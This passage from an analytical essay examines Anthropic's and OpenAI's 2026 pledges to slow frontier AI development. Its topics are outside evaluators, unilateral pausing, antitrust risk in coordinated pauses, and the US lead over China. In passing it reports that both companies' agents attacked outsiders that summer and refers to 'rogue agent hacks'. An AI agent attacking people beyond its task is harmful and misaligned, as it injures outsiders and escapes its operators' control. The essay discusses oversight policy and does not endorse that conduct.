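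That criticism is too harsh if the essay is an opening offer, since somebody has to propose a measure before companies can negotiate a number. But the essay has almost no direct value as a promise yet. OpenAI did pause in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost", but it hasn't promised to pause again under stated conditions that outsiders could check.

### Did Anthropic move OpenAI?

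In autumn 2026, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Both companies also called for slower progress. This seems to support Amodei's long-standing argument that good practice at one company spreads to others, but the two might have made similar promises without paying attention to each other. Both had seen their agents attack outsiders that summer, and both faced pressure from their own staff and from government.

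The order of events on slowing down favours these common causes as an explanation. OpenAI announced its August pause more than three weeks before Amodei's first essay, and news of Altman's idea for a joint pause came out the day before the essay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic as the second leading company to reveal such a pause. If either company influenced the other at this stage, OpenAI may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit that it had paused too.

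The evidence for Anthropic's influence on OpenAI is better on evaluators. Altman promised outsiders access similar to an employee's on the same day that Amodei proposed it. This is hard to explain as a coincidence, because shared alarm about rogue agents could have led OpenAI to many other measures, such as publishing more test results or spending more on security.

But OpenAI took another 65 days to name its assessors, gave them narrower access, and presented the programme as a response to the White House accord. The accord might have produced the same programme without Anthropic's pledge. Or the pledge may have influenced OpenAI indirectly by shaping the accord, which the companies signed 17 days later. Amodei notes that the accord advocated steps similar to his own, but that doesn't show where the government got the idea.

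Anthropic's pledge probably changed what Altman promised, but it may have had much less effect on what OpenAI did. A good test would be whether OpenAI now adopts a waiting period for new models. Even if it does, Anthropic might not deserve all the credit, because the AI Futures Project wrote about such waiting periods before Amodei proposed one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a different problem, which is that staying in the lead also pushes rivals to move faster. Mowshowitz argues that this is a bad trade if the practices rivals copy are inadequate. Whether it is a bad trade also depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the race, which can't be measured from the autumn's events.

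### Should a company slow down alone?

The investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that companies that want to slow down can do so without waiting for the government. Anthropic has partly answered him by delaying a training run and adopting a 14-day wait, but it is asking for a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Amodei thinks the longer wait is necessary but won't adopt it unless rivals have to do the same.

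He can defend this with the logic of an assurance game, but Häggström rejects that defence on moral grounds. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or prevent it. He supports a proposal called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin defended it in reply.

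If the remaining developers are likely to cause disaster anyway, one company stopping removes little risk directly. For people as worried as Häggström, the second half of the proposal therefore matters more than the first. Governments would find it hard to ignore a leading company that gave up its main business because it thought the work too dangerous, and that might do far more good than the company's stopping does directly.

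Amodei replies that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks AI has great benefits, that careful developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safety was impossible. Anthropic itself would decide when the evidence was strong enough, as with DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objected that AI companies shouldn't be policing themselves. Amodei largely agrees that the end goal should be outside regulation. His second essay asks for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on the speed of self-improvement. He also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model, even one that a company uses only internally. They still disagree about whether voluntary steps bring such laws closer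 or give politicians an excuse to wait. California's SB 53 is some evidence that voluntary steps bring them closer.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. A company can legally slow development for its own reasons, and rivals who notice can do the same. But if they agree to slow down together, customers may get worse products than they would have under competition, and a court may treat the agreement as illegal whatever its purpose.

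This makes the most useful kind of pledge the one with the most legal risk. A conditional promise lets a company slow down without being left behind, but "we will slow down if you do" is close to the offer to cut output together that Farrell and Rabin describe. A unilateral promise carries less legal risk, but the company that makes it can fall behind its rivals. Companies can also state their conditions in public and leave rivals to respond, but they risk a claim that the statements formed an agreement.

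On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers made that claim in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The case may be hard to prove, because publicly supporting a policy is very different from agreeing to dates and limits. But the lawsuit gives companies a reason to keep their statements vague, even though definite, matching commitments would be worth more.

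Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both can be right, because a company needs no waiver to admit evaluators or delay its own training, but it may need one to negotiate a common limit. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

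The experts have some reason for caution, because a few rich companies that may lawfully agree on how fast to improve their products could use the same meetings to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. A law that sets the waiting period for everyone would avoid this, since the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. It would also cover developers that never wanted to slow down, but only those within the government's reach.

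### China and the American lead

The most common argument against slowing down is that Chinese developers would carry on and overtake the Americans. This is the replacement argument applied to countries. It is strongest if Chinese developers are close behind and less careful, or if their government would use powerful AI in ways others fear.

Amodei accepts part of it. He wants the United States to slow down only as far as it can without losing its lead, and he thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also wants to lengthen it by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Suppose China is nine months behind and tighter controls would hold it back by another three. American companies could then delay by up to a year and still stay ahead, provided they all slowed down together and nobody stole their models.

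On these numbers, the argument is weak against what Anthropic has promised, which would delay it by a few weeks. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would use up several months, by the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the size of the lead would start to matter.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead would last, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

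This signal would require a much bigger sacrifice than Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons, which his officials hardly valued. But the Soviet experience shows the danger of signals that the other side can't check. Chinese officials would have to believe that the American pause was genuine and that no secret government project was continuing. Reports by an American non-profit, from which the inspected company had removed the most informative evidence, would be unlikely to convince them.

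Amodei acknowledges that verifying an agreement with authoritarian governments would be hard. In his second essay he welcomes a step that requires less trust, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House arranged with China in September. Each country could learn sooner when the other's systems had gone wrong, though the hotline doesn't oblige either to slow down.
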